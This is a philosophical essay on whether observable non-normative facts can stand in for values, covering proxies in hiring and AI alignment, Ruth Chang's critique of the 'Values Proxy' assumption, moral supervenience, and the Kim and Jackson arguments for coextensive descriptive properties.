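# Can observable non-normative facts stand in for values?

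## What it means for a fact to stand in for a value

A proxy for a value is something observable that people use in place of something they value and cannot observe directly. For example, a hiring committee wants the best candidate but cannot tell from the applications who that is, so it measures how closely each CV resembles those of people the firm has hired before. Schools similarly use test scores in place of education. The question of when such substitutions work belongs partly to metaethics, the study of what values are and how they relate to other facts, and partly to value theory, the study of what is good and how goods compare.

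The answer depends on what the committee wants from the substitute, which might be evidence about who is best, a target to give its recruiters, or a formula that is never wrong. It also depends on what distinguishes a value from an ordinary fact.

### Evaluative, normative and non-normative

"Normative" is the widest of the terms. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, follows the usual practice of applying it to anything to do with oughtness, value, virtue or merit. Philosophers divide normative properties into evaluative ones, such as being good, bad or better than something else, and deontic ones, such as being required, permitted or forbidden. Berker argues for a further family, the fitting, which includes being admirable and being blameworthy.

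Tappolet points out in *The normativity of evaluative concepts* that evaluative concepts include specific ones such as fair, generous and courageous, and that "good" itself has several uses. A thing can be good without qualification, good for someone, or good of its kind, as when Sophie is a good philosopher and a mediocre cook. The committee's "best" is a judgement about how good something is of its kind.

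Evaluative properties also come in degrees, whereas, as Berker observes, no action is ever "more required" than another. A proxy for "better than" therefore has to put things in the right order. A typing test that every competent typist passes may let the committee separate the good candidates from the bad ones but not identify the best, because it does not rank the people who pass.

A non-normative fact is one that a person can state without saying that anything is good, bad, right, wrong or supported by reasons. A proxy must do more than avoid evaluative words. The description "the candidate whom the committee ought to hire" contains no evaluative words and would always identify the right candidate, but it gives the committee nothing to measure.

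"Is cruel" is evaluative, because anyone who calls an act cruel implies that it is bad in a way. The word also describes the act, and philosophers call concepts that do both thick. In Tappolet's example, to call someone courageous is partly to say that she can stand up to danger. Philosophers have long disputed whether a thick concept can be split into a purely descriptive part and an evaluation, and the blog post *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005) sets out this dispute for "cruel" and "brave". If the split worked, the descriptive part would be an obvious candidate for a proxy. But "knowingly causes intense suffering" is too broad to stand in for "cruel", since a battlefield surgeon without anaesthetic does that and is not cruel. Adding "needlessly" helps, but it introduces an evaluation, because what counts as needless depends on what is worth the pain.

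"Is painful" is non-normative on the ordinary understanding, since it reports how something feels. Someone who holds that pain is bad in every possible case is making a substantive claim that connects a non-normative property with an evaluative one. "Harm" is harder to classify. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Ruth Chang (2021) asks whether a self-driving car harms its passenger if it swerves to miss a fox and so exposes the passenger to a slight risk of death. A count of injuries would be non-normative, but deciding what counts as harm may require a judgement about which risks and setbacks matter.

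"Is judged good by experts" is the easiest to misclassify. It states a non-normative fact about an evaluative judgement. A pollster with no opinion about wine could establish that nine in ten sommeliers rate a bottle highly, and those sommeliers could all be mistaken. The pollster must identify experts by something like diplomas or years of practice, because defining an expert as "someone whose judgements are sound" would require the pollster to make an evaluative judgement.

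*Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng's account of a talk that Chang gave at Oxford in February 2025, describes a hiring proxy on which candidates should resemble the people already hired who "are doing well". "Doing well" is evaluative, so the hiring committee has a non-normative proxy only once it replaces that phrase with something like two years' service or a certain appraisal score.

### Three meanings of "people's values"

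The phrase "people's values" can refer to what people care about, to what is good for them, or to what is valuable. For example, a man who has kept up a quarrel with his brother for twenty years might care most about winning it, which would be a fact about his psychology. Making peace might well be better for him. What would be best overall could be different again, since that also depends on his brother's interests and perhaps on which of them wronged the other.

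If the aim is to find out what a person cares about, the target is already a non-normative fact, a psychological one. We have to infer this hidden fact from visible ones, such as what the person says and does. That can be very hard, but it involves no step from fact to value.

If the aim is to find out what is good for a person, whether facts about his wants can stand in for it depends on a theory of welfare. If a person's good consists in getting what he wants, facts about his wants match it exactly. But that theory is an evaluative claim, and no survey of wants could establish it. If the aim is to find out what is valuable, one person's wants are not enough without some account of how they weigh against everyone else's claims.

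Research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, often does not choose among these meanings. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers in the field and finds that most do not define values and instead rely heavily on "preferences". *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) likewise describes a tendency to assume that preferences are concrete manifestations of values.

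The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, says openly which sense of "values" he means. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he separates the everyday sense, the things people use to resolve moral dilemmas, from a technical sense close to utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He means the technical sense, and he recommends talking about preferences to avoid confusion. This choice leaves open whether satisfying people's preferences would be good for them, or good in general.

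In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) thinks that preferences are the wrong target. Chang imagines a narcissist who always prefers his own interests. One could correct his logic and his factual errors without changing those preferences. To guarantee that they reflected human values, one would have to require that he respond properly to those values, so the guarantee would rest on the values themselves.

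This argument seems right that a person's preferences are not guaranteed to match what is valuable. It is weaker against using preferences as evidence of what is valuable, since most people are not narcissists, and it does not count against using them to learn what someone cares about. Still, preferences are mixed evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists desires, evaluative judgements and acts of will among the reasons behind them. A viewer may prefer one film to another because they judge it to be better art or because they want an easy evening.

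### Three grades of standing in

At a minimum, a proxy serves as evidence of a value by indicating it reliably over some range of cases. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes machines that find features highly correlated with being a successful employee. The employer can then treat the finding as decisive, give it some weight, or ignore it.

A proxy has a more demanding role when it serves as a goal, because someone then tries to bring it about and relies on the value to come with it. The most demanding relation is what philosophers call necessary coextension, in which whatever has either property also has the other in every possible case.

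A fact that reliably indicates a value may not be safe to use as a goal. Suppose that on a street of restaurants, the longest queues form outside the places with the best cooking. A visitor can find good food by following the queues. But an owner who wants a longer queue can get one by removing half the tables. The queues were good evidence of good cooking because good cooking had been producing them, but removing tables can produce a queue even if the cooking is bad.

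A safe goal does not have to match the value everywhere. Parents who want what is good for a small child may aim at getting the child to bed by eight. In an ordinary household this can work for years. It would be a poor rule during a house fire, but the parents do not need an eight o'clock bedtime to be good for the child in every possible case.

A property that perfectly matched a value would be enough for the other two purposes, at least for that value, if someone knew what the property was and could tell which things had it. Both conditions are demanding. Many philosophers accept supervenience, the thesis that things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way, and some of them argue that it implies a matching property always exists.

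Suppose they are right, and imagine a library that holds every possible list of candidates, with each candidate described in complete non-normative detail. One list contains all and only the good hires. Knowing that this list exists doesn't help the committee, because the obvious way to recognise it would be to judge which candidates are good, and the committee wanted the list so that it wouldn't have to make that judgment.

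Two properties can also match without being identical. Berker's example is maximising consequentialism, on which an act is required if and only if it leads to the best outcomes. He argues that this does not make being required a form of being best. To capture the view, he thinks, one has to add that the act is required *because* it leads to the best outcomes. So two properties might coincide in every possible case without that explaining why they do. A hiring committee could use the match to hire well without knowing why it holds.

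### Chang's Values Proxy

Chang attacks an assumption she calls Values Proxy. As Cheng reports it, the assumption is that one can "always" achieve an evaluative end V by "pursuing a non-evaluative proxy P across a wide range of circumstances". Chang attributes it to the designers of AI systems, but as a claim about values it applies equally to a committee with a stack of paper. It concerns proxies as goals, so the committee is supposed to achieve V by pursuing P.

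The claim is strong because of its quantifiers. If "usually" replaces "always", the claim becomes a rule of thumb, which a few bad hires would not refute. If it covers only one firm in one year, the firm can check it by seeing how its recruits turn out. Chang need not deny either of these weaker claims, and on Cheng's account she allows that current designs can achieve impressive results in the short term. If the range instead grows to include every possible circumstance, Values Proxy is as broad as the claim of a perfect match, and it also requires that someone be able to pursue the proxy successfully.

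The claim that facts can always stand in for values can also mean that every evaluative end has a workable proxy. For some ends, a proxy seems easy to find. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* notes that anyone who knows what a pen is knows that a good one must write legibly. It is harder to find a proxy for being a good colleague.

There is a further ambiguity, in the order of the quantifiers. Values Proxy could mean either of the following:

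- There is one proxy P such that, in every circumstance in the range, pursuing P achieves V.
- In every circumstance in the range, there is some proxy P such that pursuing P achieves V.

Chang's reason for rejecting Values Proxy counts mainly against using a single proxy for a value in all circumstances, rather than a different proxy in each. She reports only that she has "axiological reasons", or reasons drawn from the theory of value, for thinking that non-evaluative proxies cannot approximate values across different circumstances. She is a little more specific in her workshop draft, where she says that different circumstances will call for different proxies and different relations among them. For example, resemblance to past hires might be a useful proxy for a firm while its work stays the same, but mislead it once the work changes. Using this proxy can also mark down good applicants merely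 because they are demographically unlike the existing staff, as a recruitment system at Amazon did with women.

This is a good reason to doubt that any simple proxy will work everywhere. But it doesn't rule out a separate proxy for each circumstance, and a defender of proxies can combine these into one of the form "P1 in circumstance C1, P2 in circumstance C2", and so on for as long as necessary. If the circumstances can themselves be described in non-normative terms, the result is a single non-normative condition, however unwieldy.

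Chang begins a reply in the draft with Aristotle's view that nobody can list in advance every factor that may bear on an evaluative end in all possible circumstances, which is why people need practical wisdom. If Aristotle was right, nobody could write down the long condition that covers every such factor, but it does not follow that no such condition exists. The dispute about proxies depends a good deal on distinguishing these two claims.

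Chang's other writings contain complaints that are easy to confuse with this one. In *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, she warns against systems that approximate human values with "surface-level data points". That is a weaker charge than the rejection of Values Proxy, since non-normative facts can be far from superficial, such as how a candidate would behave over ten years in the job. *3 Dogmas of Normativity* makes the more radical suggestion that the normative domain may be fundamentally unlike the non-normative one. But properties of fundamentally different kinds could still belong to exactly the same things, so this does not show that no match exists either.

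Chang illustrates the mistake with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did so too. In the draft, Midas wanted his daughter's love, health, friendship, worthwhile achievements and peace in his kingdom, and assumed he could get them by getting something non-evaluative. Gold is a fair proxy for some of these over a modest range, since a king with a full treasury can feed his household and pay a doctor. But it fails as the one thing to pursue in all circumstances, because Midas also needs food he can eat.

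The Midas story shows how badly one proxy can fail, but not that every proxy would, so a defender of Values Proxy may answer that Midas simply chose a poor one. Russell draws a different moral from the same fable, which Cheng reports as a warning that in AI design you get what you ask for, not necessarily what you want. On Russell's telling, Midas might have been all right with a better-worded wish. Chang thinks no wording in non-evaluative terms would have been good enough across a wide range of circumstances. The fable alone does not show this, so she needs the argument from changing circumstances.

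Her alternative is to build systems that, for the most part, process evaluative facts themselves. According to the draft, considered evaluative judgements are the most natural way to get at those facts. The earlier point about experts makes this awkward for her, because it is a non-normative fact about a panel that it judged a candidate fair-minded. By the definitions above, a machine that works from a record of such judgements is working from a proxy. It may be a much better proxy than resemblance to past hires, because the panel was at least trying to assess the quality the committee cares about. But the panel can be wrong, and then the record won't match how fair-minded the candidate actually is.

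## Evaluative differences and the facts they depend on

The idea that some non-normative fact always matches a value rests on supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement might be like the first in every other respect, with a manager who takes the same sum by the same method from an equally trusting client, spends it on the same things and does the same harm for years afterwards. It seems that the second act could not be right if the first was wrong. Anyone who thought it was right would have to point to some further difference, such as the client's consent.

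McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, points out that a genocide exactly like Rwanda's in every other respect could not have been wonderful. The same kind of point holds for everyday promises, and he thinks a single general thesis explains all these cases better than a long list of separate ones. The moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave a further reason, which is that we can accept that some physical facts just happen to be as they are, but not that one act just happens to be wrong while an otherwise identical act is right.

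R. M. Hare gave the idea its modern form in 1952. In a passage that Franzén quotes in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, Hare imagines two pictures by the same artist, one a replica of the other. We can say that the pictures are exactly alike except that one has a signature, but not that they are exactly alike except that one is good. A listener would ask what makes that one good, and "nothing" would not be an acceptable answer. Hare thought that the meaning of "good" requires there to be some other difference but does not settle what it is. Franzén finds it odd in the same way to say that two cocktails differ only in that one is tasty, or two comedy routines only in that one is funny, so the point also applies outside morality.

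Another version of the thesis, about judgements, holds that a person makes a mistake if she believes two cases are alike in every other respect but judges one right and the other wrong. For example, if an examiner marks two word-for-word identical essays on the quality of their writing and gives one 58 and the other 71, at least one mark is wrong. We can know this without knowing what mark the essays deserved.

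### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Philosophers state the thesis in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could be, down to the last detail, and the actual world is one of them. The properties on which evaluative properties supervene are called base properties. The three main versions are:

- **Weak supervenience:** in every possible world, if something has an evaluative property F, it has some base property G such that everything in that world with G has F.
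- **Strong supervenience:** in every possible world, if something has an evaluative property F, it has some base property G such that everything with G, in any possible world, has F.
- **Global supervenience:** any two possible worlds with exactly the same pattern of base properties have exactly the same pattern of evaluative properties.

In symbols, strong supervenience is □∀F∀x[Fx → ∃G(Gx & □∀y(Gy → Fy))], where □ means "in every possible world", F ranges over evaluative properties and G over base properties. Weak supervenience is the same formula without the second □.

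That one symbol matters a great deal to anyone who wants a proxy. Suppose that in the actual world acts are right exactly when they maximise happiness. Weak supervenience allows another possible world in which acts are right exactly when they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the demand to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. If a nurse tells a dying man a comforting lie that maximises happiness, the lie is right in the first world, but the same lie in exactly the same circumstances is wrong in the second. Weak supervenience requires only that each world be consistent within itself, and both are. So "maximises happiness" is a perfect proxy for rightness in the first world but an unreliable one in the second.

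This is a problem even for someone who cares only about real decisions, because deciding means comparing several options and taking at most one. If the nurse tells the truth, the lie she considered exists only in other possible worlds. Weak supervenience leaves open whether maximising happiness would have made the lie right in those worlds. Strong supervenience settles this, because any G that guarantees rightness in one world guarantees it in all of them.

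Hare accepted only the weak version, as did Simon Blackburn, who later built an argument against moral realism on it. Franzén's explanation is that they believed all necessity comes from the meanings of words, and that no non-evaluative description entails, by its meaning alone, that a thing is good. If both beliefs are true, no base property guarantees goodness in every possible world. Most philosophers have since given up the first belief. James Dreier objects, and Franzén agrees, that the original intuition supports the strong version just as well. We are as confident that nobody could have been exactly like St Francis in every descriptive respect without being good as we are that nobody actually is.

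Strong supervenience entails both weak and global supervenience, but philosophers dispute whether global supervenience entails strong supervenience. Global supervenience alone is of little use to a hiring committee, which has to compare candidates rather than worlds. It allows two worlds that differ in even one base detail to differ in value to any extent.

### What belongs in the base

All three definitions leave open which properties count as base properties. Nicholas Sturgeon has argued that each of the usual answers conflicts with some serious view of ethics.

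On the most common view, evaluative differences depend on natural properties, which are roughly those that the sciences study. But a theist may think that God's wishes matter ethically, and those are not natural facts. Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, gives the example of two worlds that are alike in every natural respect but could still differ in what people have reason to do, because only one has an afterlife.

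A second answer is that ethical properties supervene on non-ethical ones. This conflicts with a combination of two views. The first is that goodness and pleasantness are the same property, which makes pleasantness an ethical property. The second is that pleasantness is a basic feature of the world, so that two worlds could differ only in how much of it they contain. Such worlds would differ ethically without differing in any non-ethical respect. Few philosophers hold both views, but Ridge argues that the combination does not seem false by definition, as it would have to be if supervenience on the non-ethical were true by definition.

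Frank Jackson holds that evaluative differences depend on differences in descriptive properties, meaning those that descriptive words such as "round" or "badger" can pick out. One of Sturgeon's worries is that a language like ours may lack words for some of the differences that matter. Other philosophers doubt that words can be sorted into descriptive and evaluative ones at all. If the thesis instead allowed evaluative differences to depend on properties of any kind, it would be trivial, because an ethical difference is itself a difference in properties.

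Ridge's repair combines two of these answers. He proposes that two worlds cannot differ normatively without differing in either their non-normative or their descriptive properties. He thinks anyone who rejects one half must accept the other, because the only reason to deny supervenience on the non-normative is a belief that normative properties are themselves descriptive. McPherson replies that someone could reject both halves, for example by identifying goodness with pleasantness and also thinking that Jackson's definition of "descriptive" fails.

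McPherson prefers to define the base by exclusion. It contains every property except sui generis ethical properties (those neither reducible to nor continuous with properties of other kinds) and properties whose definitions have to mention such ethical properties. He thinks all moral realists should accept that ethical properties supervene on this base. For those who think ethical properties are natural, this is trivially true, because the base then includes the ethical properties.

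This makes the thesis widely acceptable but less useful to someone looking for a proxy. If goodness is a natural property, it counts as a base property, and a naturalist can satisfy the thesis by citing goodness itself. A committee would then learn only that good candidates are good. Supervenience can provide a stand-in only if people can state the base facts in non-normative terms. This version of the thesis is close to Jackson's, so the worries about language apply to it.

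The thesis can also become trivial if the base includes a thing's exact location, since then, as Ridge notes, no two things in the same world are ever alike in every base respect. Atiq (2020), in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism*, raises a similar problem about the property of being Fred. If this is in the base, nobody else can match Fred, and Fred cannot be both good and not good. Atiq argues that philosophers have always had repeatable properties in mind, meaning ones that more than one individual could have. Being the author of *Waverley* is repeatable, because someone other than Walter Scott could have written it. A proxy needs this restriction too, because "is Fred" might pick out the best candidate this year without helping the committee judge the next one.

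### How strong the necessity is

Strong supervenience involves two claims of necessity, and philosophers disagree about which kind of necessity each involves. It is conceptually necessary that bachelors are unmarried, because the meanings of the words guarantee it. It is metaphysically necessary that gold atoms have 79 protons. Chemists had to discover this, but nothing with a different number of protons could have been gold.

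If both necessities in strong supervenience were conceptual, every good thing would have some base property that guaranteed its goodness by the meanings of words alone. Few philosophers believe that meanings settle ethics to that extent. On a popular alternative, it is a conceptual truth that every good thing has *some* base property that makes its goodness metaphysically necessary. Someone could know this without knowing which property it is.

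In *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, Roberts (2018) argues that even the mixed thesis is not a conceptual truth. She thinks the usual arguments for it overlook two views that are at least coherent. The first is that a feature that makes one act wrong may not make another wrong, and may even make it right. The second is that we may be unable to explain what makes an act kind without using other evaluative words, such as "considerate" or "thoughtful". If people can hold these views without being confused about what "wrong" or "kind" means, then the meanings of the words do not establish supervenience, though supervenience may still be true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to arguments of this sort, it is still hard to believe that two worlds could be exactly alike in base respects although Doris's action is brave in only one of them.

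Hattiangadi (2018) argues in *Moral supervenience* that strong supervenience is false if moral properties are non-natural. Suppose that utilitarianism is true and that a trolley driver may kill one person to save five. We can still conceive of a world with all the same natural facts in which killing the one is forbidden. People who believe it is forbidden may be mistaken, but their belief is coherent. Hattiangadi then argues that, in morality, what is conceivable in this way is also possible. She grants that nobody can easily imagine Hitler doing everything he did and doing no wrong, but she thinks disgust may explain this. Her argument needs only one exception, which can be a less horrifying case.

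The obvious weak point is the step from what we can conceive to what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the case of someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium. He can conceive that it is 100 or that it is 110, but he should not conclude that some possible plutonium atoms have 100 protons and others 110. Similarly, we may be unsure whether utilitarianism is true without thinking that it is true in one world and false in another with the same natural facts. Streumer (2024) also defends the thesis in *Standing up for supervenience*, arguing that denying it has very implausible consequences.

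Kit Fine proposed an intermediate position. He distinguishes three sources of necessity: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order (quoted in Schwarz, *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*). Gideon Rosen has developed the third. *What Is Normative Necessity?* (Rosen 2020) defines a claim as normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. Rosen thinks that the basic principles of ethics are necessary in this sense, but that a non-naturalist should not regard them as metaphysically necessary. *Scanlon's modal metaphysics* (Rosen 2017) had already argued that some of these principles are metaphysically contingent.

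Dreier objects that this makes morality depend too much on luck. On Rosen's view, a parent's love for a child could have been evil even if everything else about the parent, the child and the love had been the same. This is a real problem for Rosen's view, but it makes almost no difference to someone who wants a proxy to use in the actual world. The alternatives that a hiring committee considers all involve different non-normative facts, such as a different recruit or a change in the firm's work. By Rosen's definition, the basic principles stay the same in all of these alternatives, and no change in non-normative facts would lead to a world where they fail.

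If Hattiangadi is right that strong supervenience fails, the committee still needs a principle that covers the options it will reject, and normative necessity could provide one. If Roberts is right, understanding the word "good" does not give the committee enough reason to accept supervenience, so it needs another. Metaphysical necessity matters much more to the argument that every value has a non-normative match in all possible cases.

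### Covariation and explanation

Supervenience alone does not establish that evaluative differences depend on the facts they supervene on. It is only a relation in which two kinds of property vary together. Two squares cannot differ in area without differing in side length, or in side length without differing in area. Because the covariation is the same in both directions, we cannot tell from it whether one explains the other. Every property also supervenes on itself, even though nothing explains itself.

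Most people who accept supervenience also believe in dependence. They think the embezzlement was wrong *because* of what the manager did to the client. But this is a further claim, and philosophers disagree about how to complete the explanation. On one proposal, Alice's state is bad because she is in pain and because there is an ethical law that pain makes a state bad. If so, a machine with a complete record of everyone's pains would still lack part of what explains the badness, namely the law, which is a normative fact.

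Supervenience also leaves open which facts matter. McPherson points out that his thesis allows the moral significance of the Rwandan genocide to depend on the location of an atom on Mars. Nobody believes that it does, but ruling this out requires a moral judgement about what is relevant. McPherson leaves such judgements out of the thesis because they would make it much more controversial. Roberts similarly allows that it might take every base property of the entire world around a thing to guarantee its value.

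The most serious practical limitation is that supervenience applies only to things that are *exactly* alike. No two real candidates are, and the thesis does not imply that a small difference in the underlying facts makes only a small difference in value. One sentence of consent from the client could turn the embezzlement into a loan. A committee that wants to learn from past hires has to assume that candidates who are similar in the respects it measures will usually be similar in quality. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the committee needs evidence for it from the hires themselves.

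### Base facts and observable facts

A proxy also has to be observable, whereas base facts need not be. To make the two embezzlements alike, we had to hold fixed the client's trust and all the long-term consequences. An auditor cannot observe trust directly, and nobody on the day of the theft could have observed its effects twenty years later. As Atiq notes, the narrower the base, the stronger the supervenience claim. "No difference in value without an observable difference" is therefore a much stronger claim than any of the versions above, and the bank manager example does not support it.

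Hare's example of two pictures shows how observable non-normative facts can fail to stand in for values. In his example, the same artist painted both pictures at about the same time, one is a replica of the other, and we do not know which came first. Suppose that the artist spent a year working out how to paint candlelight in the first picture and then copied it in a week, and that no viewer can tell the two apart. Many people would say that the first picture is the greater achievement, even though the copy is just as pleasant to look at.

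This is consistent with supervenience, because the pictures differ in a fact that their value depends on. The artist solved a problem in making one and repeated the solution in making the other. But someone who scores the pictures by how they look will give both the same score, so at least one score will be wrong as a measure of achievement. We can know this without knowing which picture deserves the higher score.

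One could object that a picture's value depends only on how it looks. Roberts notes that the main dispute about supervenience in aesthetics is over how much to include in the base. If history does not belong there, the pictures are equally beautiful, but that would not show that they are equally great achievements. Anyone who leaves history out of a proxy for achievement has to argue that history is irrelevant to achievement, which seems very hard to do.

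A picture's history often leaves traces. An X-ray might reveal corrections under the paint of the first picture, since artists tend to make changes while they are still working out a composition. A dealer could then use the corrections as evidence of which picture came first. But if this artist made all her mistakes on scrap paper and burned it, the X-rays could look the same too. One picture would still be the greater achievement, but nobody could tell which by examining the canvases.

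## The argument for a coextensive non-normative property

Two pictures with identical X-rays can still differ in how the artist made them, so suppose we could consult every base fact about a thing, including its whole history and its relations to everything else. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1984 that if a family of properties strongly supervenes on a base, every property in the family has an exact match built out of base properties. Frank Jackson used a similar argument about ethics in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) and concluded that ethical properties are descriptive properties.

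On Kim's account, a normative property and its non-normative match are necessarily coextensive. Jackson goes further and holds that they are one property described in two ways. A proxy requires at most necessary coextension.

### Kim's derivation

Schmitt and Schroeder (2009), in *supervenience arguments under relaxed assumptions*, set out Kim's argument for any supervening property. Let V be an evaluative property, such as being a good act. The argument then has four steps:

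1. Take every possible thing that has V, in every possible world.
2. Form the profile of each one. A profile goes through all the base properties and says of each whether the thing has it or lacks it.
3. Things with the same profile are alike in every base respect, so by strong supervenience they are also alike in V. Each profile from step 2 belongs to at least one thing with V, so everything that fits it has V.
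4. Join these profiles into a single disjunction, "fits profile 1, or fits profile 2, or ...", and call the property of satisfying it D.

Everything with D has V, because each profile in D guarantees V. Everything with V also has D, because its profile is one of the disjuncts in D. So, necessarily, a thing has V if and only if it has D (□∀x(Vx ↔ Dx)).

D contains no evaluative words, since a profile only specifies which base properties a thing has and lacks. But V determines which profiles go on the list, and, as with the library of candidates, the argument doesn't require anyone to know which ones do.

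A hiring committee wants to know who is better than whom, and "better than" is a relation between two candidates. In *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, Leuenberger (2018) proves a version of Kim's result that also covers relations. Each entry in the matching list for "better than" would describe, in base terms, what two candidates are like and how they are related.

### A case with three features

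Suppose that acts have only three base features: whether they give pleasure (P), whether they meet a need (K) and whether they cause suffering (C). Suppose also that an act is good when it causes no suffering and either gives pleasure or meets a need. There are eight possible combinations of these features, or profiles, and three of them are good.

| Pleasure (P) | Need met (K) | Suffering (C) | Good? |
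|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | no |

D is the disjunction of the top three rows: (P & K & not-C) or (P & not-K & not-C) or (not-P & K & not-C). A clerk with this table could sort acts into good and bad without any opinion about what makes an act good. For example, changing an unconscious patient's drip meets a need without giving pleasure or causing suffering, so the clerk would use the third row to classify it as good.

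Here the list reduces to a short formula, "no suffering, and either pleasure or a need met". Kim's argument would produce a list even if no such formula existed, so it doesn't show whether real values have one.

The argument also doesn't determine which rows belong on the list. Eight profiles can form 2⁸, or 256, different lists, counting the empty one, and the table has three good rows only by stipulation. Someone who thinks that pleasure is worthless might list only the two rows in which an act meets a need and causes no suffering. She and someone who accepts the table's three good rows can agree that goodness supervenes on the three features, and supervenience gives neither of them a reason to change her mind.

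We can add a fourth feature, that the person affected had forbidden the act, and stipulate that this always removes the goodness. For example, a doctor gives a patient a painless blood transfusion that he needs but has refused on religious grounds. Each of the eight rows now divides into a forbidden and a permitted version, which makes sixteen profiles. The old disjunction does not include the fourth feature, so it covers both versions of its three rows, or six profiles. It is wrong about the three in which the person had forbidden the act. The correct disjunction contains the other three.

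Goodness no longer supervenes on pleasure, need and suffering, because two transfusions can be alike in all three and differ in goodness when only one patient refused. Step 3 therefore fails for the three-feature base, so this is not a counterexample to Kim. The match is exact only if the base is complete, meaning it includes every feature that can make a difference to the value.

A complete base can leave out features that never affect value. If the day of the week is irrelevant to whether a transfusion is good, nobody needs to record it, though deciding that it is irrelevant requires an evaluative judgement.

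The old disjunction is wrong about three profiles in sixteen, but the share of acts it gets wrong depends on how often those profiles occur. In a hospital where hardly anyone refuses treatment, it would almost always give the right answer. It would still be wrong every time it classed treatment as good when the patient had refused it. A long record of success in that hospital would therefore be weak evidence that the base was complete.

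### Jackson's version

Jackson starts from sentences about whole worlds rather than from the profiles of things. Brandom (2006), in *Jackson—Week 6*, quotes the argument in full. Jackson takes a sentence E that contains ethical words, such as "somebody acted wrongly", and collects all the possible worlds in which E is true. For each of these worlds, some sentence, perhaps an enormously long one, gives its complete descriptive nature. D is the disjunction of all those sentences.

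E entails D, because every world in which E is true has its description on the list. D also entails E. If E were false in a world that fitted one of the descriptions, that world would match another in every descriptive respect but differ from it ethically, which global supervenience rules out. So E and D are true in exactly the same worlds. Jackson then says the same reasoning applies, with the necessary changes, to predicates such as "is right".

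Majors (2005) explains in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* why Jackson thinks ethics differs here from the mind. Many physicalists accept that a world could be physically just like ours but also contain a ghost with thoughts of its own. Physical language could not describe the difference between the two worlds. Jackson thinks ethics has no equivalent of the extra ghost, so we could also draw every ethical distinction in descriptive terms.

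Allan Gibbard has a related argument that begins with plans. He imagines someone who has decided what to do in every situation that could arise. She will do A1 in circumstances C1, A2 in circumstances C2, and so on. Everything she regards as the thing to do then has a single complex property, that of being A1 in C1, or A2 in C2, or one of the others. A defender of Values Proxy could offer Chang this combined proxy in place of a single simple one. Suikkanen observes in *Non-Naturalism* that Gibbard is an expressivist, who thinks that ethical judgements express attitudes such as plans, but that his argument does not depend on that view.

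### Whether supervenience is strong enough

Jackson relies on global supervenience, which compares worlds. In *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, Williamson (2001) objects that global supervenience does not imply that ethical properties are coextensive with descriptive ones. Stronger supervenience claims do imply this, but he considers them more dubious than the one Jackson cites. Schmitt and Schroeder likewise cannot see how Jackson gets from sentences to properties, unless he makes the controversial assumption that global supervenience entails strong supervenience.

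To see the gap, suppose that a world consists of two exactly similar halves, and that in each half a man breaks an exactly similar promise, but only one of the men acts wrongly. It might also be that every world with the same base pattern contains one wrongful breach and one innocent one. If "same evaluative pattern" means only that, global supervenience holds, and the sentence "somebody acted wrongly" matches a description of the world. But the two acts have the same profile, even if we include their relations to everything else. Any list of profiles that covers one act therefore also covers the other, so no list can match "is wrong".

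The stricter definition of global supervenience that Leuenberger uses excludes this case. It requires that whenever we can pair the things in two worlds so that partners have the same base properties, partners also have the same ethical properties. The two worlds can be the same world, so we can pair each man with his double in the other half. The men have the same base properties, but only one acts wrongly, so the case violates the definition.

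Jackson could also have started from strong supervenience, which seems a better basis for the argument because the embezzlement example already compares two acts rather than two worlds. Suikkanen puts the argument in this form, with profiles that include an act's natural relations to everything else in its world. He notes that an opponent could resist the argument by rejecting strong supervenience, but he thinks Jackson's argument for identity fails even if we grant it.

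Including relations in the base makes strong supervenience more plausible, but it creates another problem. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, like Jackson, argued from global supervenience by enlarging the base. In Leuenberger's example, a particle-for-particle duplicate of me might live in a world without gold and so be unable to think about gold. We can restore the supervenience by adding to the base a property such as being in a world where some atom has 79 protons. If we add every such property definable from the original base, the strict form of global supervenience implies strong supervenience on the enlarged base, and Kim's result should then give the coextensive property.

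Leuenberger objects that Kim's result holds only if the base properties form a set, and some collections are too large to be sets. He proves that the enlarged base is a set only if there is some limit, possibly an infinite one, to how many things a possible world can contain. He doubts there is such a limit, because whatever limit someone proposes, it seems possible for a world to contain more duplicates of David Lewis than that. If he is right, a property can globally supervene on the base properties without having any definition in base terms, even an infinitely long one.

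This is a serious objection to the claim that every value has a match in absolutely every possible case. But it is not much of a problem for proxies, because we can limit the cases we consider. If we consider only worlds with fewer things than some infinite number, the enlarged base is a set and the argument works for all of those worlds. A hiring committee, for example, doesn't need a proxy that works in larger worlds.

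Ralph Wedgwood resists the argument by rejecting philosophers' usual assumption that all possible worlds are possible relative to one another. This matters for step 3, which compares things in different possible worlds. On Wedgwood's view, two worlds could each be possible relative to ours but not to each other, and his version of supervenience does not compare such worlds. Schmitt and Schroeder show that a good act in one of them could then have the same profile as an act in the other that is not good. The profile would therefore not guarantee goodness, and Kim's argument would fail.

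They then reject this way out, and it does seem to give up much of what made supervenience attractive. Both acts are possible relative to our world, and they are alike in every base respect, yet only one is good. This would probably be unacceptable to someone who was sure that if the first embezzlement was wrong, the second had to be wrong too.

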